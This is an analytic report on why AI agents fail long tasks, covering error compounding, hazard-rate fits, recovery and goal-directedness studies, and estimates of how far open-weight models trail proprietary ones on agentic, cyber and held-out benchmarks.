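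If the hazard is constant, a model's 50% horizon also determines its horizon at every other success rate. The task length that it completes 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon should be about a seventieth. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% and 50% horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, and Ord considered the difference from 32% to be within the margin of error. The exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter, although Ord did not compare them formally. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

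The human results looked different. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, whereas a constant hazard would put success at 12 hours at only 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate each time task length doubles instead of squaring it.) People might be better at correcting mistakes, but the human curve also combines people of different ability, which would flatten it.

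In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard for agents too. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, relies on another analyst's fits of a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

success at length t = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the overall scale and k sets the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, and k was significantly below 1 for every model. As models improved, k changed little while the overall hazard fell. So most of the progress on METR's tasks looks like a general reduction in errors, as the compounding account would predict, rather than a change in how failures accumulate.

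But the hazard may not actually fall during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve like this can appear even if the hazard is constant within every task, because some tasks are harder for agents than others that take people equally long. For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and four hours on the rest. Its overall success rate on one-hour tasks is 55%. A single constant hazard would then give 30% at two hours and 9% at four hours, but the mixture gives 38% and 25%. The mixture's rates are higher because the long tasks the agent completes are mostly of the easier kind, not because it becomes more reliable partway through. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

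METR's tasks do differ in this way. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each task, six runs would all have the same result on only 3% of the tasks.

Repeated runs can help separate differences between tasks from changes within a task. In METR's older data, Zhao found signs of a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models. In the newer data, the strictest comparison showed the same signs for three of five models. A less strict comparison, limited to tasks that people had been timed on, showed them for none of ten. Even the positive results depend on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. End-of-task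 results generally can't be used to check this assumption.

### When steps are not independent

Testing whether steps are independent requires records of individual steps. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In the first two fields, where every step was labelled, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. If steps were independent and all runs equally difficult, an error in one step would not change the chance of an error in the next.

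Differences between runs could also produce such a ratio. If 90% of runs had a 1% error rate per step and the other 10% had a 60% error rate, a step would be about 15 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one, even if the steps within each run were independent. Experiments that change only the history are better evidence.

In one version of Sinha and colleagues' addition task, the model received one word per turn and kept a running total. They supplied the dictionary and the order of the words, so the model needed neither outside knowledge nor a plan. Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, answering without first reasoning, were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than half the runs correctly. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

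The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more often the model got the new turn wrong, an effect they call self-conditioning. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level, so the length of the text did some harm too. In very large models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, length did almost no harm, but earlier errors still lowered accuracy.

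Reasoning before each answer eliminated the effect of earlier errors. Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode were just as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were wrong. This could be because they work out each answer afresh, or because reinforcement learning has made them less likely to continue patterns in their context. Telling models to check their earlier answers was not a reliable substitute, because some made new mistakes while checking.

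Zhao found another reason reasoning models can still lose accuracy, which is that lengthening a task can lower their success on its early steps. Each task was a chain of small calculations that used the previous result and numbers from lists in the prompt. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Most of the loss came from the longer lists, which added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text) to the prompt. With gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered the success rate on the first 48 by about 32 percentage points.

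Qwen3-8B also did much worse on the second half of its 48-step chains than on the first. If the second half had been as reliable as the first, the share of runs with all 48 steps right would have been about 50 percentage points higher. When Zhao gave the model the correct halfway result and asked for the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task. A fixed accuracy per step cannot explain the drop, because it would make both halves equally reliable.

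Neither experiment is agentic, because the model never chooses an action that changes its surroundings. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested how past failures affect agents in ALFWorld, a text-based household where an agent might have to find an object and put it somewhere. They paused runs partway through and inserted failed actions with their error messages into the history, without changing the household or the number of actions left. One inserted failure lowered success by 4.3 to 4.7 points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral text of the same length also lowered success, but in every comparison the failures lowered it more, by 1.9 to 3.8 points.

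These effects are small compared with the differences between models on many agentic benchmarks, but real runs can contain many failures. After reading annotated failures from other researchers' tests, Sinha and colleagues estimated that agents repeated or built on their own mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop, an online shopping test. Deciding which failures count is subjective, and we can't tell from the logs whether those runs would have succeeded with a correct history.

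### What recovery adds

The formula's other assumption, that every error is fatal, is false. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs where they made a mistake.

If a model recovers from a share r of its errors, only the remaining 1 − r are fatal, and the length it completes half the time becomes:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))

A model with 99% accuracy per step that never recovers from errors has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it recovers from half its errors, it has the same chance at 138 steps, as does a model with 98% accuracy that recovers from three quarters of its errors. Accuracy per step alone can't reverse the order of two models between short and long tasks, but recovery can, and tests of single questions don't measure it.

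Wang and colleagues compared ALFWorld runs with and without rejected actions:

| Model | Runs with an error | Success without errors | Success after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 9.4% | 80.5% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.1% | 78.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.0% | 60.2% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.3% | 41.5% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.0% | 40.1% | 8.2% |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well in runs without errors, but Claude had errors in eight times as many runs, which explains most of its much lower overall score (39.3% against 76.4%). The models also differ in how often they succeed after an error, and their ranking on this measure differs somewhat from their ranking in error-free runs. However, Gemini's top success rate after an error is based on only 5% of its runs, probably a handful. Harder tasks also produce more errors, so the last column partly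 reflects which tasks were difficult for each model. Since a rejected action usually leaves the household unchanged, recovering from one is easier than repairing real damage.

There is only weak evidence that recovery in one setting predicts recovery in others. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined runs in which an agent recovered from one error and later made another. The agent recovered from the later error in 76.0% of cases when both errors were of the same type, but in only 47.5% when the types differed. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered because feedback from the environment exposed them. Agents working in a terminal noticed their mistakes more often but, with less useful feedback, stayed stuck.

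Details of the harness can affect recovery, although Rahman and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on the task and its feedback and not on the harness. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave 13 open-weight models the same error message in different ways, for example in a new user turn (*Same Error, Different Recovery*). This changed whether models retried, corrected the call or stopped, and no single method was best for every model. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models tend to repeat a call they have just seen fail, and attributes 83% of this effect to the text of the failed call, which the model tends to copy. A model may therefore seem poor at recovery because of how its harness records failures.

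Recovering from visible errors does not guarantee success on long tasks either. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival simulation, most agents eventually overcame explicit errors, though often only after much trial and error. They had more trouble preparing ahead and remembering details when no error message prompted them. For example, ten configurations completed a whole farming cycle, but none cooked more than one basic type of meal.

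### Do models use the skills they have?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to isolate this kind of shortfall by measuring a model's sub-skills first. They then asked how fully the model used them in a larger task. They define goal-directedness as:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result)

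A score of 1 means the model did as well as its own skills allow, so even a model with poor skills can score 1. A score of 0 means it did no better than random choices. For example, suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high and a model's measuring skill should allow 16.8 cm. If the model builds a tower of 16.2 cm, its score is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

The four tasks involve three to five toy blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high:

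| Task | What the model must do | Sub-skills measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks with a noisy tool and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Do the same but build the towers, despite random changes to its actions and distracting text | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
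| Combined | Do all of this without being told the heights | All five |

The researchers estimated how well a model would do if it fully used its skills by simulating the task with the errors the model had made in the separate tests. For information gathering, the simulation adds a typical measuring error to each block's true height, picks the two blocks that then seem tallest and records their true combined height. The estimate therefore already accounts for how ordinary errors combine. A score below 1 means the model did worse than expected from its separate skills.

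The researchers tested eight models: three from Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash), three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and two from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Most scored below 1 on some tasks, especially those that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the others when they also had to plan it, which lowered their scores.

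All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and built a poor tower anyway. This looks more like too little effort than too little skill. The researchers also ruled out text length as the explanation. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its skills allowed.

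In a separate test of persistence, a 15-block tower collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, the models that built the highest towers were also more goal-directed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which is some evidence of a stable trait. But the tasks share sub-skills and all use the same blocks, so this doesn't show that the trait would carry over to office work or web research.

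The measure also excludes runs that a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, which could hide some of the worst failures of persistence. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, so the results may not hold for current agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the newest models from their developers in the test. The researchers compared goal-directedness with performance on the block tasks but not with an independent measure of general capability, so goal-directedness may simply rise as models improve.

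*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-OSS-20B's moves through a grid with the best possible moves, instead of with its own sub-skills. The model made more poor moves on larger grids and those with more obstacles. When the grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its poor moves were towards the key. The researchers caution that failures may reflect limited capability instead of weak pursuit of the goal. Partly for this reason, they let the model see the whole grid. This removed the need to gather information, where Everitt and colleagues found the largest shortfalls. Because the study tested only one model, it also can't show whether goal-directedness differs between models of similar general capability.

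Of these explanations, compounding requires only ordinary skill, and it can explain large gaps between models that score almost the same on questions. Accuracy on single steps doesn't capture recovery or persistence, but these would be a separate agentic ability only if models of equal general capability differed in them consistently across several kinds of work.

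## How much further behind are open-weight models on agentic tasks?

Long tasks can magnify small differences in ordinary skill, so a gap in scores isn't a reliable way to tell whether open-weight models trail proprietary ones by more on agentic tasks than at answering questions. Many researchers therefore measure an open-weight model's lag by how many months earlier a proprietary model reached the same level.

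Compounding affects lags much less than it affects scores. Suppose an open-weight model is as accurate on each step as a proprietary model from four months earlier. If long tasks only add more of the same steps, the two models will also tie on long tasks, and the lag will be four months at every length. A longer lag on long tasks would therefore suggest that they require another ability, such as recovering from errors. But two models that seem tied on a short test may still differ slightly, and a long task would magnify that difference.

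### Looking back and looking forward

This definition measures the lag back from an open-weight release. The lag can also be measured forward from a proprietary release, as the time open-weight models will take to match it. The two measures differ if the two groups improve at different speeds. Suppose proprietary models gain 24 points a year on some index, open-weight models gain 16, and the gap is 8 points. Proprietary models passed the current open-weight level four months ago, but open-weight models will need six months to reach the current proprietary level.

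scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated both for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Kimi K3 fell between two OpenAI models from February and March, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The forward estimate starts from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April. The overall Chinese trend would reach that model's estimated score after 11 months, and the separate trends of Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, would reach it after just under nine. Most evaluators look back, because looking forward requires a forecast.

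A backward-looking lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched or beat an open-weight model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

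### The gap in 2023

The idea that open-weight models are especially weak as agents dates from the early days of agentic benchmarks. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight interactive settings, including a command line, a database, a card game and an online shop. The best proprietary models were far ahead of the open-weight models, although Liu and colleagues noted that open-weight models had competitive scores on several other benchmarks.

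However, the open-weight models were small. The researchers had limited computing resources, so they included none with more than 70 billion parameters, and 13 of the 19 had 13 billion or fewer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 40 times as many as the largest of them. Ruan and colleagues could also predict the best proprietary models' AgentBench scores from non-agentic benchmarks. The 2023 gap was real, but explaining it doesn't require a separate agentic ability.

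### The general lag

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best proprietary ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. In Raschka's December count, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

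These general lags are measured partly on agentic tasks. At least seven of the 39 benchmarks in Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of its index were agentic. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models released years apart on one scale. Both indexes use item response theory, so each test's influence depends on the data, and neither index gives agentic tasks a fixed weight.

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index with fixed weights, which it revised in June 2026 to give agentic tasks more weight. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 gives 20% of the weight to office work with files and business software, 25% to software engineering and command-line tasks, and 15% to scientific work in a terminal, so agentic tasks make up 60% of the index.

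When scaling01 compared the Intelligence Index with Epoch AI's index in July, agentic tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index. If open-weight models had an extra lag on agentic tasks, they should look worse on that index than on Epoch AI's. Kimi K3 looked better on it, at 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Fitting smooth trends to Chinese and American models also gave a shorter lag on the Intelligence Index (2.9 months) than on Epoch AI's (6.1 months).

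The indexes differ in more than their agentic share, though. Epoch AI's index includes research mathematics, where Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Kimi K3's score on that index was also a preliminary calculation by scaling01. scaling01 suspects that developers can easily train for the tests in the Intelligence Index, which would make the lag look shorter than it is on unfamiliar work.

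### Short and long cyber tasks

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared how far open-weight models lag on short and long tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The 70 short tasks each tested a specific skill, such as reverse engineering. In the long tasks, a model had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. AISI estimates that one of these, a 32-step exercise called "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours.

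On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. On the 32-step exercise, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

DeepSeek V4-Pro's results differed more between the narrow tasks and the long exercise. It matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on the narrow tasks. On the long exercise, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best proprietary models at cyber tasks. It therefore lagged by at least seven months on that exercise. AISI found broadly similar results in its other simulated networks.

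Both models fell further behind on the longer tasks, which is some of the best evidence for an extra lag. But GLM-5.2's two lags differ by only one Anthropic release. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out 73 days apart, so a slightly different result on either test could have changed its lag by more than two months. AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The narrow tasks are probably agentic too, since each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens. If so, the comparison is between shorter and longer agentic tasks and doesn't include question answering.

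It's also unclear what held the models back. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that a model may stall because it lacks the cyber skill for a particular step or because it lacks the agentic ability to keep planning and acting over a long task. Missing cyber skill would be more likely if every run stopped at the same obstacle, and a general difficulty with long tasks would be more plausible if runs failed in many different places. AISI's average progress curves don't show which of these happened.

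### Two other views of the cyber lag

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in the same month and seems to have found the opposite pattern. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities but only to GPT-5.2 in overall capabilities. Going by release dates, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on cyber tasks and six months behind overall.

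CAISI's estimate of the cyber lag agrees with the one from AISI's narrow tasks. CAISI's overall lag is longer, but the overall measure also includes software engineering, where most of the visible gap lies, so the longer lag doesn't mean that GLM-5.2 was further behind on question answering. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on this test.

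GLM-5.2 scored close to models released weeks before it on question-answering tests. It scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 90.9% for Opus 4.8, which came out 19 days earlier, and the two were within about two points of each other on three mathematics tests. Most of these scores are above 90%, so the tests do little to separate the models, but GLM-5.2 seems to have almost no lag on questions, compared with at least four months on agentic tasks. On FrontierScience, a harder set of science problems, Opus 4.8 led by 79.5% to 74.5%, with a standard error of about three points for each score.

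Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer cyber lag, with GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on its cyber index in October 2026, six to seven months behind. That is two or three months more than the general lag Epoch AI reported in May, but the estimates cover different periods and models. In April, AISI observed some of its largest jumps in cyber capability, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. A jump like this by proprietary models can lengthen the lag even if open-weight models keep improving at the same speed.

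A lag of that size isn't unique to agentic tasks, either. In September, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of visual and spatial reasoning using photographs of furniture assembly. A longer lag than average on an agentic task may therefore reflect weakness in the task's subject, or in vision, rather than in agentic ability.

### Lags in time horizon

METR's time horizons cover a wider range of software work. In 2025 METR ran six DeepSeek and Qwen models eight times each on 131 tasks and concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were similar to the best models of late 2024.

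METR's time-horizon estimates and release dates also show how far each open-weight model lagged behind proprietary models. Qwen2.5-72B had a time horizon of about 5 minutes in September 2024, a level GPT-4 had reached 18 months earlier. DeepSeek-R1 reached 27 minutes in January 2025, 90 days after a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 29 minutes. The updated R1 of May 2025 reached 31 minutes, almost six months after OpenAI's o1 reached 39 minutes.

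DeepSeek-R1 does not fit the idea of an extra agentic lag. In Raschka's count, it was 130 days behind on the general index and 90 days behind in time horizon. The updated R1 had a longer agentic lag, but its estimated time horizon is very uncertain, with an interval of 13 to 64 minutes. Compared with the central estimates for proprietary models, the bottom of that range would mean a lag of 11 months and the top six weeks.

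METR may also have underestimated the open-weight models. It spent about one working day getting the best performance out of each, less than it had spent on some earlier models. Some of the proprietary models also ran in different harnesses.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found a lag of about 4.4 months, close to Epoch AI's general lag. In Mozilla's fit, proprietary models complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models do, and their time horizon doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is the number of doublings in that ratio multiplied by the doubling time:

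log₂(1.74) × 5.5 ≈ 0.80 × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months

Open-weight models double faster in this fit, every 3.9 months. If that trend continued, open-weight models would reach the current proprietary level in about 3.1 months (0.80 × 3.9). This estimate conflicts with scaling01's forward estimates, in which Chinese models take much longer to catch up than their backward-looking lag suggests.

Mozilla calls its estimate a simplified reproduction, and it may rest on few recent open-weight results. METR warns that it may evaluate models late or not at all, and in 2026 a forum user, louismegatron, pointed out that the newer version of METR's data, Time Horizon 1.1, contained no Chinese models. Using older results for open-weight models would mix two sets of tasks, because METR (2026) had expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer.

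### Harbor-Index

Shi and colleagues' Harbor-Index, which has 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks, allows a comparison across many kinds of agentic work. They ran four proprietary and five open-weight models on every task, once in Terminus-2 and once in a second harness. The second harness was the developer's own for the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and Anthropic's Claude Code for the other six.

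The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed, along with its general scores from Epoch AI's index and CAISI's FrontierScience results. Dashes mark missing scores.

| Model | Type | Second harness | Terminus-2 | Epoch AI's index | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Proprietary | 28.0 | 19.5 | 158.2 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proprietary | 20.7 | 15.9 | – | 79.5 |
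| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 13.4 | 11.0 | 156.6 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 8.5 | 9.8 | – | 74.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 6.1 | 8.5 | 151.6 | – |
| MiniMax M3 | Open-weight | 3.7 | 6.1 | – | – |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Proprietary | 4.9 | 4.9 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 4.9 | 3.7 | – | 73.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Open-weight | 2.4 | 2.4 | – | – |

The three leading proprietary models beat every open-weight model in both harnesses. This is more impressive because Shi and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had mostly failed, which should put those models, and perhaps their successors, at a disadvantage.

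However, Alibaba's proprietary Qwen3.7 Max did worse than the open-weight GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also proprietary, led GLM-5.2 by four tasks in the second harness but by only one in Terminus-2.

The agentic ranking broadly agrees with the general scores. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 are in the same order on Epoch AI's index and on Harbor-Index. On Epoch AI's index, Gemini is 1.6 points below GPT-5.5 and 5.0 points above Kimi K2.6, but on Harbor-Index in Terminus-2 its score is closer to Kimi's. Gemini, a proprietary model, therefore does worse as an agent than its general score suggests, although the selection of tasks may have lowered its result.

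In a rough comparison, the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 is larger on agentic tasks than on questions. They are 0.28 logits apart on FrontierScience questions. On Harbor-Index's agentic tasks, they are 0.55 logits apart in the Terminus-2 harness and 1.03 in Claude Code. However, each Harbor-Index gap has a standard error of about 0.5, and Claude Code probably favours Opus, since Anthropic makes both.

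Timeouts explain some of the gap. The six lower-scoring models ran out of time in 36.7% of runs, compared with 18.7% for the top three. Shi and colleagues reached all six through OpenRouter, an intermediary service, so slow connections may have contributed. In runs that didn't time out, the top three completed about 22% of tasks and the other six about 9%, so most of the gap remains.

Harbor-Index can't be used to measure the lag precisely because it includes no older proprietary models. GLM-5.2 scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had released almost four months earlier, so its lag was probably at least that long. But even this is uncertain, because the two models' scores in Terminus-2 differed by only one task.

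*AgencyBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, also found a wide gap. GPT-5.2 scored 56.5%, and the best open-weight model, GLM-4.6, scored 38.6%. Qwen3-235B-Thinking came last with 27.0%, although it scores about four points higher than GLM-4.6 on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's interval for GLM-4.6 is wide, but the reversal suggests that open-weight models also differ from one another in how well their general scores predict their agentic scores.

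*AgencyBench* also counts how many attempts a model needs when a simulated user gives it feedback. On average, GPT-5.2 needed 1.46 attempts, GLM-4.6 needed 1.54, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking and Kimi K2 Thinking each needed 1.79. The researchers interpret the higher counts as a sign of weaker recovery from errors, but the counts might also reflect worse first attempts.

### Is there an extra agentic lag?

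The table collects the main estimates. Those for METR's updated R1 and for CAISI's comparisons use the models' release dates.

| Evaluator | Date | Kind of task | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | Average of leaders | 4 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | General index | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
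| scaling01 | July 2026 | Index with 58% agents and coding | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | All its capability tests | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Long cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Long cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | At least 7 |
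| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs | Leaders | About 7 |
| METR | 2025 | Software tasks | DeepSeek-R1, May version | About 6 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | METR's time horizons | Fitted trend | 4.4 |

These estimates don't establish that open-weight models are further behind on agentic tasks in general. An extra lag of two or three months on long cyber tasks is plausible, because AISI found one for both models it tested. For other agentic work, the estimates range from well below the general lag to somewhat above it. Comparisons between evaluators are especially weak because some report a single model's lag at its release, while others report an average lag or the lag at a later date.

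The lag also varies with the kind of agentic task. In figures cited by Mozilla, Kimi K3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (88.3 against 88.8) and led in web research. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional office work, Kimi K3 was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, so judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Developers produced most of the figures in this comparison themselves. But if open-weight models lacked a single ability needed for all agentic work, Kimi K3 should trail in all three areas.

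## Is the gap about acting, or about tests the models have not seen?

Many agentic benchmarks are new, and testers keep some of them private, while most well-known question benchmarks have been public for years. So if an open-weight model trails proprietary models by more on an agentic benchmark than on a question benchmark, it may be weaker at acting, or its developer may have had less chance to prepare it for the test.

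Testers keep a held-out benchmark's tasks private, which largely prevents models from memorising them. But a developer that knows what kind of task the benchmark contains can still train a model on similar ones.

Separating the effect of acting from that of unfamiliarity requires both public and held-out tests, with and without acting. If acting is the problem, open-weight models should trail proprietary ones by more on agentic tests, whether or not the tests are public. If unfamiliarity is the problem, they should trail by more on held-out tests, whether or not the tests require acting.

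### How CAISI measured an eight-month lag

CAISI (2026) tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on all four kinds, using nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick ones that made DeepSeek look weak. The two held-out benchmarks were the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that a few outside parties may have seen, and PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting programs in another language.

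To combine the results, CAISI used the simplest form of item response theory, with one capability (θ) for each model and one difficulty (δ) for each task:

P(success) = σ(θ − δ)

As before, σ converts logits to a probability. CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, weighting fields equally, and benchmarks equally within each field. It reports capability on a scale where 200 more points means about three times the odds of solving a task.

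DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, DeepSeek would succeed about 24% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 82%. DeepSeek performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

The two agentic fields, cyber and software engineering, have 40% of the weight. Abstract reasoning has 20%, and only one of the nine benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2, covers it, so this held-out test strongly affects the lag. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 lists no ARC-AGI-2 result, so the six-month lag CAISI found for that model is not directly comparable.

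The formula gives each model only one capability, so it can't represent a model that does well on familiar tests and badly on new ones, and instead averages the two. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which researchers developed the standard methods.

DeepSeek's own technical report shows a smaller gap. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score, so the other six months of the gap seem to come mostly from the choice of tests. V4 Pro trailed on three tests that DeepSeek's report left out: ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles, PortBench, and the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond.

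### DeepSeek's results on four kinds of test

The table shows one benchmark of each kind, with scores in percent and gaps in logits.

| Kind of test | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gap to Opus 4.6 | Gap to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, questions | GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Held-out, puzzles | ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | 63 | 79 | 0.69 | 1.49 |
| Public, agentic | SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
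| Held-out, agentic | PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 | 0.65 | 1.51 |

The gap with Opus 4.6 depends much more on whether the test is held-out than on whether it is agentic. Switching to a held-out test widens the gap by 0.58 for non-agentic tests (GPQA Diamond to ARC-AGI-2) and by 0.37 for agentic ones (SWE-bench Verified to PortBench). Switching to an agentic test widens it by only 0.16 when neither test is held-out (GPQA Diamond to SWE-bench Verified) and narrows it slightly when both are (ARC-AGI-2 to PortBench).

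Against GPT-5.5, the gap is again larger on the held-out tests, by 0.50 without acting and by 1.10 with it. Acting makes almost no difference on the held-out tests, and on the public ones the agentic gap is smaller than the question gap. (GPT-5.5's GPQA score is so close to 100% that rounding matters. With scores to one decimal place, the question gap is 0.81 instead of 0.98.)

DeepSeek V4 Pro did nearly as well as Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, which requires acting, but fell well behind on puzzles that require none. This suggests that acting is not DeepSeek's main weakness.

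### What four tests cannot settle

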